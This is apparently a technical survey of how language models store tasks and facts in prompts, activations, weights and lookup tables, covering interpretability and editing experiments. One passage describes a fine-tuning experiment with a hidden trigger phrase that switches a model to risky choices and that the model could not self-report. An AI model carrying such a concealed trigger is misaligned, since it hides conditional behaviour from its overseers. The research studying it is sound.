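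Dherin and colleagues call the weight change "implicit" because the stored weights never change. The model runs an ordinary forward pass, and its output equals that of a computation with changed weights. They also show that, as a prompt grows token by token, the sequence of weight changes has the form of gradient descent, the usual procedure for training. But they concede that any sequence of additive changes can take this form if the quantity being minimised can be chosen freely. Their more substantial result is for a simplified transformer with no softmax, one linear layer after attention and weights set by hand. In that transformer, the weight change is exactly one step of gradient descent on the prediction error. The proof shows that such a transformer can exist, but not that training would produce it.

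Their best evidence that the patches resemble learning is a comparison with real fine-tuning. Starting from a trained model, they fine-tuned the feed-forward weights on the same examples that the prompt contained. Test error fell similarly under both methods, and the two weight changes pointed in similar directions. The identity alone does not establish this similarity in direction. But the task was linear regression, so the result is weak evidence about a language model reading a paragraph of instructions. Goldwaser and colleagues, a group that includes three of the original authors, say plainly that being able to compress context into weights does not imply that a transformer runs this learning algorithm.

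### One edit for many queries

If an exact patch works for only one query, an approximate one might work for many. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, collect $a_i$ and $d_i$ for a set of example queries and look for the single vector and single matrix that fit them best. By least squares, the best vector is the average of the $d_i$, and the best matrix is

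$$M = \Big(\sum_i (W d_i)\, a_i^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_i a_i a_i^{\top}\Big)^{-1}.$$

For the queries $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ above, the second bracket is the identity matrix, so $M$ is $D + D'$. With more queries than dimensions, an exact fit is usually impossible, and $M$ only approximates the change for each query. Researchers often make a steering vector by subtracting activations without an instruction from activations with it and taking the mean. The calculation of the average also gives a reason for this method.

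Mazzawi and colleagues applied the method layer by layer to Gemma 3 1B and then removed the instruction from the prompt:

| Task | Accuracy with the prompt (%) | Accuracy with edited weights and no prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply a list of numbers | 100 | 100 |
| Translate French words into English | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| Translate Spanish words into English | 98.4 | 95.0 |
| Name a country's capital | 79.0 | 47.6 |
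| Recall an invented dictionary of 8 entries | 100 | 99 |
| Recall an invented dictionary of 32 entries | 100 | 91 |

Ten examples were enough for the arithmetic. The edit also made the model rewrite offensive sentences politely. The share of toxic sentences fell from 90.5% to 6.2%, about the same as with the instruction, although the rewrites matched the meaning of the reference versions less closely.

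These tasks fall at different points on the scale from selecting to supplying. The model could already multiply when prompted, so the edit only had to select multiplication. No model could have known the invented dictionary, so the edit had to supply its content. The model named 79% of capitals when prompted, so most of the knowledge was there and the edit only had to select the task, yet accuracy fell by two fifths with the edit. Mazzawi and colleagues describe these results as highly comparable to prompting, which is fair for translation but not for capitals. They also report that recall from the dictionary dropped sharply when questions used templates other than those behind the edit. The edit stored something closer to a response to particular wordings, whereas the model could use the facts in the prompt under many wordings.

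Another approach is to train a network to produce the edit. A *hypernetwork* is a network that outputs the weights of another network. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) trains one to take a document and produce, in a single pass, a low-rank update for a frozen language model. (LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is the usual method of fine-tuning with such updates.) During training, one copy of the model gets the document and a question, while another has the update and gets only the question. The hypernetwork learns to make the second copy's answers match the first's. It gets only the document as input, so one update has to work for every question about that document.

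Several variants followed within months. *SHINE* (2026) builds the update from the language model's own internal representations of the text, and *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) generates the weights for all layers together. In *Internalizer* (2026), most of the hypernetwork's parameters don't depend on the model it generates weights for, so it is easy to adapt to a new model. *vSFT* (2026) points out that people can then store and edit an adapter as ordinary text and turn it into weights only when they need it.

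This closely resembles compiling by partial evaluation, with the language model as the interpreter, the document as the source program and the hypernetwork as the compiler. But partial evaluation preserves the original program's output on every input, while a hypernetwork has only learned to approximate it on inputs like those it was trained on.

### Fast weights

Some networks write to a weight matrix themselves as they read. The idea dates from the early 1990s, when Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed networks in which one part learns to change the weights of another. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, showed that attention does this once the softmax is gone. From the keys $k_j$ and values $v_j$ of earlier tokens and the query $q$ of a later one, the head then computes

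$$\sum_j v_j\,(k_j \cdot q) = \Big(\sum_j v_j k_j^{\top}\Big)\, q = F q .$$

The left-hand side describes a list of stored items that the query searches, and the right-hand side describes a matrix of weights, $F$, that acts on the query. Each token the network reads adds $v_j k_j^{\top}$ to $F$. If one token has key $(1, 0)$ and value 10 and another has key $(0, 1)$ and value 20, then $F = (10, 20)$. Both sides give 10 for the query $(1, 0)$ and 20 for the query $(0, 1)$.

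The entries of $F$ are *fast weights*, because they change with every token, while the trained matrices that produce the keys, values and queries are slow weights. Irie and Gershman (2025) write in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* that if a network's weights are its program, then a network that changes another's weights is a programmer.

$F$ is a much better candidate for a stored program than $D$. The network can really compute it and keep it, and all later tokens read the same matrix, so it has reuse. It also interacts with the query, by multiplying it. The two are related. Dherin and colleagues show that with this kind of attention $d = Fq$, so their patch splits into

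$$D = W F\,\frac{q\,a^{\top}}{|a|^2}.$$

$F$ is fixed and contains everything from the context, and only the last factor changes with the query. Softmax prevents such a clean separation.

The price of $F$ is its fixed size. If the keys have $n$ numbers, at most $n$ of them can be at right angles to each other, and beyond that the stored values start to mix. Simple addition also can't correct an entry. If a third token has key $(1, 0)$ and value 5, $F$ becomes $(15, 20)$, and a query for the new value returns 15. Schlag and colleagues therefore proposed an update that first looks up the current value and adds only the difference:

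$$F \leftarrow F + \beta\,(v - F k)\,k^{\top},$$

where the network computes the strength $\beta$ from the token. With $\beta = 1$, the example gives $(5, 20)$, as it should. In effect, the network has an instruction for overwriting a memory location.

An ordinary transformer avoids these problems by keeping every key and value in a list that grows with the text and using softmax to concentrate on a few of them. Irie and Gershman stress that this sharp selection matters as much as the extra storage, because without it even a growing list can do no more than a fixed-size matrix. The simplest fast-weight models perform well below standard transformers. Several later designs, including RetNet, Mamba2 and Gated DeltaNet, are the same model with different rules for forgetting and correcting what is stored.

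The conversion also runs from trained weights back to data. When gradient descent trains a linear layer, each training input $x_t$ adds a term $e_t x_t^{\top}$ to the weights, where $e_t$ is an error signal multiplied by the learning rate. After training, the layer's response to a new input is

$$W x = W_0\,x + \sum_t e_t\,(x_t \cdot x),$$

where $W_0$ holds the weights from before training. This is attention without softmax, with the training inputs as keys. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) uses this form to examine which training examples contribute to a prediction, in small image classifiers and a one-layer language model. So an ordinary weight matrix, the clearest case of program in Olah's comparison, is also equivalent to an untrained matrix together with a very long list of data.

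### Attention scores as a code

Fast weights come from adding up attention over positions. Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Attention as a Hypernetwork*, add it up over heads, and this works with the softmax in place. Let head $h$ give position $j$ the attention weight $A^h_{ij}$ when it computes the output for position $i$. The whole layer then outputs

$$\sum_j \Big(\sum_h A^h_{ij}\, W^h_O W^h_V\Big)\, x_j .$$

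For each pair of positions, the bracket is a single matrix that acts on $x_j$. This matrix is a weighted sum of fixed matrices, one per head, with the attention weights as coefficients. The layer is thus a small hypernetwork, in which the attention weights for each pair form a code that configures another network. Schug and colleagues call this other network the value network.

Suppose one head copies a number unchanged and another copies it with its sign reversed. If their attention weights for some position are 0.8 and 0.2, the layer multiplies that position's number by 0.6. Swapping the weights makes the multiplier −0.6. With only one head, the code could make the contribution larger or smaller but could not change its sign.

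To see whether trained transformers use this code, Schug and colleagues built a symbolic version of Raven's matrices, an intelligence test in which people complete a three-by-three grid of patterns. Each panel in their version is a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 7, and four rules, drawn from a set of eight, determine how the numbers change along each row. They kept a quarter of the rule combinations out of training. With enough data and a large enough model, transformers solved about 80% of the problems that used those combinations.

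The attention weights in the last layer formed clusters that closely matched the rules. A simple classifier trained to predict the rule from these weights could also predict it for unseen combinations. In one version of the model, the codes for addition and subtraction were very similar, which suggests that the model used one operation for both. The results were similar for logical functions that the models had to infer from examples, although no model could handle functions whose terms were all new.

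A rule might be readable from the attention weights even if the layer doesn't use them to carry it out. Two changes to the architecture test this more directly. Cutting the number of heads to one noticeably reduced accuracy on unseen combinations. That fits the theory, but the drop may have occurred because a single head can't attend to several places in different ways. The second change, adding a ReLU inside the value network and rescaling the code across heads, improved accuracy on unseen combinations without extra parameters, especially in small models with little data. In language models with 50 million parameters, it brought the performance of attention without softmax close to that of ordinary attention. Schug and colleagues trained all their models from scratch, and they leave open whether large pretrained models develop a similar code.

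### Tasks carried by a single activation

If a prompt's effect passes through activations, an activation might be able to replace the prompt. In 2023 Roee Hendel, Mor Geva and Amir Globerson reported that a language model condenses the examples in a prompt into a vector that represents the rule the examples follow. When they put this vector into the model's activations for a new input, the model applied the rule without seeing any examples.

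Eric Todd and colleagues found similar objects in the same year and named them *function vectors*. According to Dherin and colleagues, Todd's team intervened on individual attention heads' outputs, identified the heads responsible from the effect on the answer, and built the vector from what those heads produce. The vector triggered the task in contexts unlike the one it came from. Later layers must treat it as a reference to an operation rather than a fixed step from one meaning to another, because if the task is to give a word's opposite, no single step leads both from "hot" to "cold" and from "cold" to "hot".

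A function vector fits the working definition of a program well, because it stays the same while the inputs change and its effect depends on the input. But it begins as an activation, which Olah's table classes as program state. Once someone saves it and adds it to every input, it is in practice a parameter. It probably selects a task rather than supplying it, since the layers that use the vector must already be able to do the task, such as finding opposites.

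### Fine-tuning that amounts to adding a vector

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found several cases where fine-tuning produces something no richer than a vector, even though it changes weight matrices. They studied a surprising kind of generalisation, in which a model that learns only the distances from "City 12345" to other cities may then answer factual questions about the real city behind the code name. Other tasks taught a model an unnamed mathematical function from its inputs and outputs, or trained it to pick the risky or the safe option when neither was labelled as such.

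They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B with rank-64 updates, which could push the activations in up to 64 independent directions. For the riskiness task, changing a single layer worked as well as changing all of them. They measured what the update added at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all the added vectors lay along the same line, though their size and sign could vary. For the "safe" model, the words closest to this direction included "lowering" and "cautious".

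If the update amounts to a single vector, adding that vector alone should have the same effect. Vectors Wang and colleagues extracted from the updates reproduced the generalisation on the function task, though less reliably. Vectors they trained directly matched or beat the low-rank updates on every task except one with a hidden trigger. For cities and functions, they added the vector only where the code name appeared, so it worked much like a new embedding for that name.

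The obvious way to get such a vector is to subtract the activations for the code name from those for the real name. The result also works in early layers, but it pointed in a quite different direction from the trained vectors. Vectors from repeated training runs on the same function were not much alike either. Many different vectors can evidently have the same effect, so finding one that works does not identify the one the model would otherwise use.

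In the task with the hidden trigger, the model had to choose the risky option if the prompt contained a certain phrase and the safe one otherwise. Adding the same vector at the last token of every prompt gave nearly perfect accuracy on new examples of the same kind, even though the correct choice depended on the prompt. When Wang and colleagues restored the original attention queries at that token, the trigger stopped working. The vector probably changes the query so that the last token attends to the phrase when it is present, much as an embedding row can redirect attention. The model was also expected to become able to report that it had a trigger, but neither the vector nor the low-rank update achieved this.

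At the layer where it enters, a constant vector acts as data and a weight change acts as program, though later nonlinear steps can make the vector act as program too. So replacing fine-tuned weights with a vector can change the edit from program to data at one layer and still leave the model's answers much the same.

Steering vectors cannot always replace weight changes. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors for mathematics. They matched full fine-tuning on nearly every combination of model and test, and occasionally beat it. Where they fell short, low-rank updates usually closed the gap, presumably because what these updates add to the activations can depend on the input. The paper interprets the result as selection, on the working assumption that a steering vector can only amplify features the model already has.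 That assumption is plausible for a pretrained model, but it is not true of constant vectors in general. Williams and colleagues trained only the biases of a network with random weights, which had no learned features to amplify, and it still learned to classify images.

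## Whether stored facts can be separated from stored procedures

Mazzawi and colleagues used one method to write both facts (the invented dictionary) and a choice of procedure (multiplication) into a model's weights. A normally trained network might still keep most of its facts in one set of parameters and most of its procedures in another. If so, someone could correct the facts without disturbing the procedures. Two recent experiments are relevant to this possibility. One gave a language model a separate table for short phrases, and the other tried to cut memorised material out of ordinary weights.

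### Statements and routines

AI researchers of the 1970s debated whether to represent knowledge in *declarative* or *procedural* form. Declarative knowledge consists of statements that a general reasoning method can use, and procedural knowledge consists of routines for carrying out tasks. The same knowledge can take either form. A blog post, *Stanley on the Procedural/Declarative Distinction* (2012), quotes an example from Dienes and Perner. A computer could produce the same database either by storing the statement that every human is mortal and applying general rules of inference to it for each new person, or by running a routine that marks each new person as mortal on entry.

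Winograd (1974), in *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, treated formal logic and ordinary programs as opposite extremes. A statement in logic is valid whatever else the system contains, so people can add or correct facts one at a time. But the system has to search for the facts relevant to a question, and the logic systems of the time could usually handle fewer than a hundred facts. A program doesn't have to search, because the programmer has decided in advance which piece runs when. But changing one subroutine can disrupt others that use it.

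Most programs mix stored facts with stored procedures. In Winograd's example, a program that calculates orbits has some of its astronomy in stored constants and some in the calculation itself. Programming languages such as Planner were meant to bring facts and procedures closer together. In logic, one can state that X is on Y if X is on Z and Z is on Y. In Planner, this becomes a procedure for establishing that X is on Y: first establish that X is on some Z, then that Z is on Y. Carl Hewitt's *actor* formalism went further and treated everything as a procedure, even the number 3, which would receive messages such as a request to add itself to another number. Winograd thought this approach was uniform but often less natural than the usual division between facts and procedures. Minsky, in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* (1974), also wanted to connect factual and procedural contents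 more closely.

In a 1975 chapter on the controversy over declarative and procedural knowledge, Winograd wrote that "many things we know are best seen as procedures", such as how to stack toy blocks. The philosopher Jason Stanley later took the distinction to concern only how a machine derives a piece of knowledge. The blog post objects that the two forms are different kinds of state, because a routine's assumptions are built in and the system never represents or consults them.

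A better guide to whether something is a fact or a procedure is whether many different processes can use it, since on either reading its content doesn't settle the question. By that standard, the invented dictionary in the edited weights was partly procedural, because recall dropped sharply when a question used unfamiliar wording.

### Feed-forward blocks as memories

The best-known proposal about where transformers keep facts points to the feed-forward blocks. Cheng, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, trace it to work by Mor Geva and colleagues in 2021. The block's formula can be written as a sum over neurons,

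$$W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x) = \sum_i \sigma(k_i \cdot x)\,v_i ,$$

where $k_i$ is a row of the first matrix and $v_i$ is a column of the second. Each neuron compares the running vector with its key $k_i$ and, if they match, adds its value $v_i$ to the stream. A key might respond to "capital" and "Spain" together, for example, and the matching value might raise the score for "Madrid".

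Later work supported this picture. In 2022, one group identified "knowledge neurons" tied to particular facts. Another traced factual recall to particular feed-forward layers and used this finding to build ROME, which rewrites a single fact in the weights without retraining.

But the formula holds for every feed-forward block of this type, whatever it computes. With $e = 0$, the OR/AND network computes OR as $\text{ReLU}(s) - \text{ReLU}(s-1)$. Described as a memory, this network has two entries, with values 1 and −1, but few people would call OR a pair of facts. The key-value description therefore can't separate facts from procedures by itself. Successful edits show that researchers can change some facts locally, but the same layers may also hold procedures.

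### A table for short phrases

Instead of looking for facts in existing weights, one can give the model somewhere else to put them. Cheng and colleagues, from DeepSeek and Peking University, did this in January 2026 with a module called Engram. In the version they published at the ACL conference in July, Cheng and colleagues call it Deep Sparse Embedding. It works as follows:

1. The model merges tokens that differ only in details such as capitals, accents or a leading space. This shrinks a vocabulary of about 128,000 by 23%.
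2. At each position, it takes the phrase formed by the last two merged tokens and the phrase formed by the last three. There are about ten billion possible pairs and far more triples, too many to list, so eight hash functions convert each phrase into eight row numbers. Different phrases sometimes share a row, but they rarely share all eight.
3. It fetches the sixteen rows and joins them into one vector $m$ of 1,280 numbers.
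4. Two learned matrices convert $m$ into a key $k$ and a value $v$. The model compares the key with the running vector $h$ to get a gate between 0 and 1,

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-s)}, \qquad s = \frac{h \cdot k}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $d$ is the length of both vectors, after rescaling each to a standard size.

5. It adds $\alpha v$ to the stream, along with a small term that mixes in nearby positions.

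A score of 2 gives a gate of 0.88, and a score of −2 gives 0.12. The gate is there because a phrase can mean different things in different texts and a shared row may carry information about the wrong phrase. In samples that Cheng and colleagues plotted, the gate opened at the end of names and set phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way".

The gate also makes an Engram row interact with its context. Apart from the small mixing term, though, a given phrase always pushes the stream in the same direction, and the context changes only the size of the push. In STEM, thousands of separate gate outputs multiply the entries of a row, so the context can change the direction too. At the point where it enters the stream, an Engram row is therefore closer to data than a STEM row is.

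### The same size with and without the table

Cheng and colleagues compared two mixture-of-experts models with 26.7 billion parameters each. Both use 3.8 billion parameters on any one token and read the same 262 billion tokens of training text in the same order. One has 72 experts in each such layer for its router to choose from. The other has 55, and the parameters saved went into 5.7 billion parameters of Engram tables, which feed the 2nd and 15th of its 30 layers. The model with tables scored higher on every test. Some of the results were:

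| Test | Mainly requires | Without tables | With tables | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Recalling facts | 19.2 | 19.4 | 0.2 |
| TriviaQA | Recalling facts | 48.8 | 50.7 | 1.9 |
| MMLU | Academic knowledge | 57.4 | 60.4 | 3.0 |
| BBH | Varied reasoning | 50.9 | 55.9 | 5.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | Science questions | 70.1 | 73.8 | 3.7 |
| DROP | Reasoning about a passage | 55.7 | 59.0 | 3.3 |
| HumanEval | Writing code | 37.8 | 40.8 | 3.0 |
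| MATH | Competition problems | 28.3 | 30.7 | 2.4 |

The two purest tests of recall gained the least of these eight, though they should have gained the most if the tables were simply a better place to keep facts. The comparison used only one trained model of each kind, so a gap of a point or two on one test means little, but consistent gains across so many tests are harder to attribute to chance.

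Giving tables more of a model's capacity helps only up to a point. In smaller models of about 6 and 10 billion parameters, Cheng and colleagues varied how much of the spare capacity (the parameters a given token doesn't use) went to tables instead of experts. The best share was about 20 to 25%. At about 60%, the model did no better than one without tables. Looking up phrases evidently can't replace everything experts do.

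### Switching the table off

Cheng and colleagues tested what the tables contain by disabling them in a trained model and leaving the rest unchanged. The model kept only 29 to 44% of its original performance on tests of factual knowledge, with the largest drop on TriviaQA. It kept 81 to 93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in a passage in the prompt. They conclude that the tables are the main store of the model's factual knowledge.

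The rest of the network had adapted to having tables, as in Sadhukhan and colleagues' STAPLE model. Cheng and colleagues caution that removing the tables after training could therefore add noise to tasks that draw on several abilities, so they concentrate on the two extremes, facts and reading comprehension.

The mismatch may affect the factual results as well. For the 27-billion-parameter model, keeping 29% of its TriviaQA score would mean scoring about 15, even though it still has about 21 billion parameters with its tables silenced. An ordinary model with only 4.1 billion parameters and no tables scored 33. Either the larger model stored an unusually large share of its facts in the tables, or silencing them also damaged its access to facts stored elsewhere. Both are probably partly true. The finding that reading comprehension held up is more convincing, because general disruption should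 have harmed that too.

STAPLE showed a different pattern, in which performance fell more on school maths than on the knowledge test MMLU. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but they rule out the general claim that token tables hold facts and the core holds skills.

### How a store of facts can change reasoning

Engram improved reasoning more than recall, which is odd if its tables hold mostly facts. The proposed explanation is that lookup frees layers for other work. Cheng and colleagues borrow an example from earlier work that translated a model's internal state into words as it read "Diana, Princess of Wales". At the last token, the first two layers represented Wales as a country in the United Kingdom. The state represented a royal title by layer 4, the title of the Prince of Wales's wife by layer 5, and Diana herself only at layer 6. A network has a fixed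 number of layers, so any it uses to work out a familiar name are unavailable for using the name. A lookup can supply some of the result at layer 2.

Two measurements fit this explanation. Cheng and colleagues applied the unembedding to the running vector at every layer, as though that layer were the last, and compared the prediction with the model's final one. The model with tables came close to its final prediction in fewer layers, and the difference between the models was largest in the early layers. They also compared layers across the two models by measuring how closely they agreed on which inputs are similar and which are different. Layer 5 of the model with tables was most similar to about layer 12 of the model without them.

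That comparison used the last token of named entities, where a phrase table should help most. It doesn't show that every token gains seven layers, or that reasoning uses the layers saved. Still, moving the tables has the effect the explanation predicts. In a 12-layer model with a single Engram module, the module worked best at layer 2 and helped less as it moved deeper. Layer 1 was slightly worse than layer 2, presumably because the gate needs at least one round of attention to get any context.

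Attention may also benefit, because if a table recognises short phrases, fewer heads have to attend to neighbouring tokens. Cheng and colleagues took a slightly earlier version of the model with tables, which predicted text exactly as well as the finished baseline, and trained both models to handle long texts. On a test of retrieving several items hidden in a long text, the model with tables scored 97.0 and the baseline scored 84.2. On a test of following variables through a long text, the scores were 87.2 and 77.0.

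Even if the tables contained only facts, they would still have changed the model's procedures, because the core learned different procedures when trained with them. Silencing a table shows how the finished model depends on it, but finding the table's effect on what the core learned requires training another model without it, as in the matched comparison.

### Sorting weights by how widely they are used

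Ordinary models have no separate phrase table to switch off. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for a division within the weights. Training reduces the *loss*, a measure of how wrong a model's predictions are. The loss has high *curvature* in a direction if a small change to the weights in that direction makes it rise steeply.

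For a single memorised passage, curvature tends to be high, because a slight disturbance is enough to spoil exact recall. But when curvature is averaged over many texts, directions that serve one memorised text look flat, while directions that many texts share have higher curvature. For example, a direction with a curvature of 100 for one text in a thousand and 0 for the rest has an average of 0.1, while a direction with a curvature of 1 for all thousand has an average of 1.

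Computing the full curvature of a large model is impractical, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation known as K-FAC. For each weight matrix $W$, they collected the activations going in and the gradients coming back, which indicate how the loss responds to the matrix's outputs. They found the main directions $v_j$ of the activations, with strengths $\mu_j$, and the main directions $u_i$ of the gradients, with strengths $\lambda_i$. The matrix then splits into rank-one pieces,

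$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^{\top},$$

and the estimated curvature for each piece is $\lambda_i \mu_j$. They kept the pieces with the highest curvature until these made up a chosen share of the total, and set the rest to zero. With strengths of 3 and 1 for the gradients and 4 and 1 for the activations, the four products are 12, 3, 4 and 1. The first piece alone makes up 60% of the total, so a 60% threshold would delete the other three.

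The method is easiest to check on images. Merullo and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of an image classifier's training pictures, so it could learn those labels only by memorising them. Before the edit, the classifier gave the memorised label for 81.6% of these pictures and the true label for 10.5%. Afterwards the figures were 3.5% and 66.5%, and accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The classifier had already learned a general procedure for recognising objects, but the memorised exceptions had been overriding it.

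They then edited three feed-forward layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, with a 60% threshold. Exact recitation of memorised training passages fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. For famous historical quotations, which had played no part in choosing the settings, it fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. The edit did have a general cost, since perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 19.0 to 22.8. Other abilities suffered very unequally:

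| Kind of task | Share of original performance kept (%) |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106 |
| Factual questions with a source text in the prompt | 93–99 |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86 |
| Maths with much arithmetic | 66–74 |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16 |

Arithmetic does not fit the idea that curvature separates facts from procedures, although the first three rows and the last do. Arithmetic is the standard example of a procedure, yet it declined more than factual recall. In one word problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote out the same steps as the original and correctly reached $20 + 80 + 160$, but it got the addition wrong, giving 220 instead of 260. Scores on the maths part of a harder knowledge test fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while scores on the computer science part stayed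 at about 26%.

Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may have memorised many sums, as children memorise multiplication tables, in which case arithmetic is partly a store of facts. Or it may have a precise method for arithmetic that uses directions few other tasks need, in which case the edit removed a real procedure because the procedure was specialised. They acknowledge that their experiment can't distinguish between the two.

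The edit also affected some facts much more than others. Accuracy changed by only a few points on common relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% of its original value on the least common one, who runs a company. So the edit seems to separate widely used weights from narrowly used ones. This only partly matches the distinction between procedures and facts, because a common fact can survive the edit and a specialised procedure may not.

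The edit also may not remove memories completely. Merullo and colleagues do not claim that it erases them permanently, and they expect that further training could bring some back. The method also needed some examples of memorised text, which they used to choose which layers to edit.

### Keeping knowledge outside the network

In *Language for Intelligent Machines* (2021), K. Eric Drexler argued for separating stored facts from stored procedures by design. He proposed that AI systems read and write a shared store of *quasilinguistic neural representations* (QNRs). These are graphs that use embeddings at the nodes in place of words and links between nodes in place of grammar. In a store of biological knowledge, for example, each protein could have its own embedding, with links between proteins that interact.

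In a 2022 post, *QNR prospects are important for AI alignment research*, Drexler expects extensive knowledge to move into external stores that a system searches by similarity, while heavily used skills and common sense stay in the network. Large language models can recite the first 824 digits of pi, but he finds it implausible that adjusting a trillion parameters is the best way to store the 824th. He also cites a DeepMind system that retrieved text from a large collection and performed comparably to GPT-3 with a twenty-fifth as many parameters.

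The store is expected to improve safety because people could inspect and correct it much as they edit a set of statements. If many systems relied on the same store, one correction could reach them all. Winograd credited logic with this modularity, and similarity search would make relevant facts easier to find. However, in the worst case Drexler considers plausible, people could tell that an entry concerned stars and not molecules but understand little of its content.

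A commenter replied with an argument from "conservation of computation". Left to itself, a learning system would probably develop messy representations that don't fit a simple graph of parts people understand. If designers force its knowledge into such a graph and it can still do everything the unconstrained system could, then the computation people don't understand is presumably still happening in the parts left unconstrained. The better the system is at learning, the harder this will be to prevent.

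In *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, Drexler says he doesn't understand a phrase he is asked about, but that how computation, learning and capacity are distributed does affect where knowledge ends up. He also rejects the idea of one agent with one search process. In his view, different tasks call for different systems, and designers can give each system enough resources for its task without giving it vastly more. Opaque networks would remain alongside the knowledge store for skills such as fluent conversation.

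The Engram experiments support part of this answer. Once the model had tables and fewer experts, much of its factual knowledge seems to have moved into the tables, even though nobody had labelled any training text as factual. But the results also fit the commenter's worry. If Cheng and colleagues are right, the layers whose load the tables reduced took on more of the complicated reasoning. Those layers didn't become simpler or easier to interpret.

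Engram doesn't directly test either side's argument, because its rows don't have to mean anything to a person. Hashing also makes unrelated phrases share rows, so changing one row could affect several phrases. STEM's tables are closer to an editable store because they have a separate row for each token. A test of the commenter's argument would compare a system whose store people can read with an equally capable system whose store doesn't have to be readable, and measure how much opaque computation remains in each. Drexler's point about limiting each system's resources would need a separate experiment.

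The curvature results also bear on what a network could still do if its facts were stored elsewhere. The edited OLMo model answered questions from a supplied text almost as well as before, and so did the silenced Engram model. Drexler's design depends on that ability. However, the loss of arithmetic shows that stripping a network down to its widely used weights may not preserve all its skills.

Drexler also notes that a network could *distil* a store by training on its contents, so that it needn't query the store for common tasks. This would save time but leave a second copy of the knowledge in the weights. Anyone who corrected an entry in the store would then also have to find and correct the copy in the weights.

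## What this means for interpreting learned behaviour

To correct an entry in Drexler's store or in a model's own embedding table, one first has to know what the entry means. The numbers in a row of an embedding table have meaning only in combination with the weights that process them, so the table is harder to interpret than its token labels suggest. A small change to a model can show this dependence.

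### Two tables, one behaviour

A STEM block computes $y = W_d\,\text{diag}(U[t])\,\text{SiLU}(W_g x)$, so the row $U[t]$ rescales the columns of $W_d$. If we multiply the $i$-th number in every row of $U$ by a nonzero constant $c$ and divide the $i$-th column of $W_d$ by $c$, the two changes cancel. The block then gives the same output for every token in every context, even though its stored numbers are different.

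In the earlier example, $W_d = (1, -1)$ and the gate outputs are 3 and 2, so token A with the row $(1, 1)$ gets 1 and token B with the row $(1, -1)$ gets 5. Setting $c = -1$ for the second number changes A's row to $(1, -1)$, B's to $(1, 1)$, and $W_d$ to $(1, 1)$. A still gets 1 and B still gets 5, so the model behaves as before even though the tokens have exchanged rows. Someone who compared only the two tables would wrongly conclude that A and B had swapped roles.

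Comparing rows within one table is risky too. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align, from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite ones. A's and B's original rows have a cosine of 0. With $c = 0.1$ they become $(1, 0.1)$ and $(1, -0.1)$, and the cosine rises to 0.98. With $c = 10$ it falls to −0.98. Sadhukhan and colleagues report that different tokens' rows point in almost unrelated directions, but this describes the rows at the scale training happened to settle on.

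A trained model has only one $W_d$, so we can interpret each table entry relative to its own model rather than for every possible reader. We could even remove the ambiguity by rescaling every column of $W_d$ so that it has length one and its first nonzero number is positive, and moving the original scale and sign into the table. But we would have to look at $W_d$ to do this. Ordinary weights can't be interpreted alone either, since Olah's comparison ties a weight's meaning to the activations on either side of it, but this is easier to forget with a table because its rows have names.

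The reply works in practice only if researchers have methods that take the reader into account, and only if the reader stays the same.

### Nearest words

Soft prompts are a good test because their learned vectors have no labels. Researchers often interpreted them by replacing each vector with the word that had the nearest embedding. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) showed in *Prompt Waywardness* that this can go badly wrong. They trained soft prompts for GPT-2 on five classification tasks, such as judging film reviews and sorting news stories by topic. During training, they also penalised the distance between the prompt and the embeddings of a text unrelated to the task. They used 62 such texts, which were either instructions for other tasks or random sentences.

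On four of the five tasks, the nearest words overlapped with the chosen text by at least 94% on average, while accuracy fell by 2% or less compared with an ordinary soft prompt. One prompt sorted news stories with 89% accuracy even though its nearest words were an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another rated film reviews as well as usual even though its nearest words were a line of C++ code. Prompts whose nearest words described the task performed no better than the rest.

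Part of the explanation is that each word is the nearest one to a whole region of vectors, and a deep network can respond very differently to two vectors in the same region. In line with this, the loss of accuracy fell from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest.

Khashabi and colleagues trained these prompts to have misleading neighbours, so we can't infer from the result how misleading an ordinary soft prompt's neighbours are. The result does show that a vector's nearest words are poor evidence of what it does. The nearest-word method uses the table but not the core, so the rescaling argument gives no reason to expect it to work.

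### Using the model as its own interpreter

Later methods do use the core. *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (2024) introduced InSPEcT, which takes the activations a soft prompt produces in one layer and inserts them into another layer while the same model processes a request for a task description. On five tasks, the descriptions were often accurate.

InSPEcT's results depend heavily on which two layers the experimenter picks. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) point out that Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 possible pairs, most of which give nonsense. Instead, they trained a copy of that model to translate soft prompts into text, using thousands of soft prompts whose tasks they knew. On new classification tasks, the translations contained 80% of the correct category names on average. For a prompt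 that sorted sentences about drums, pianos, violins, flutes and guitars, the translation listed all five instruments and added harp, cello and banjo.

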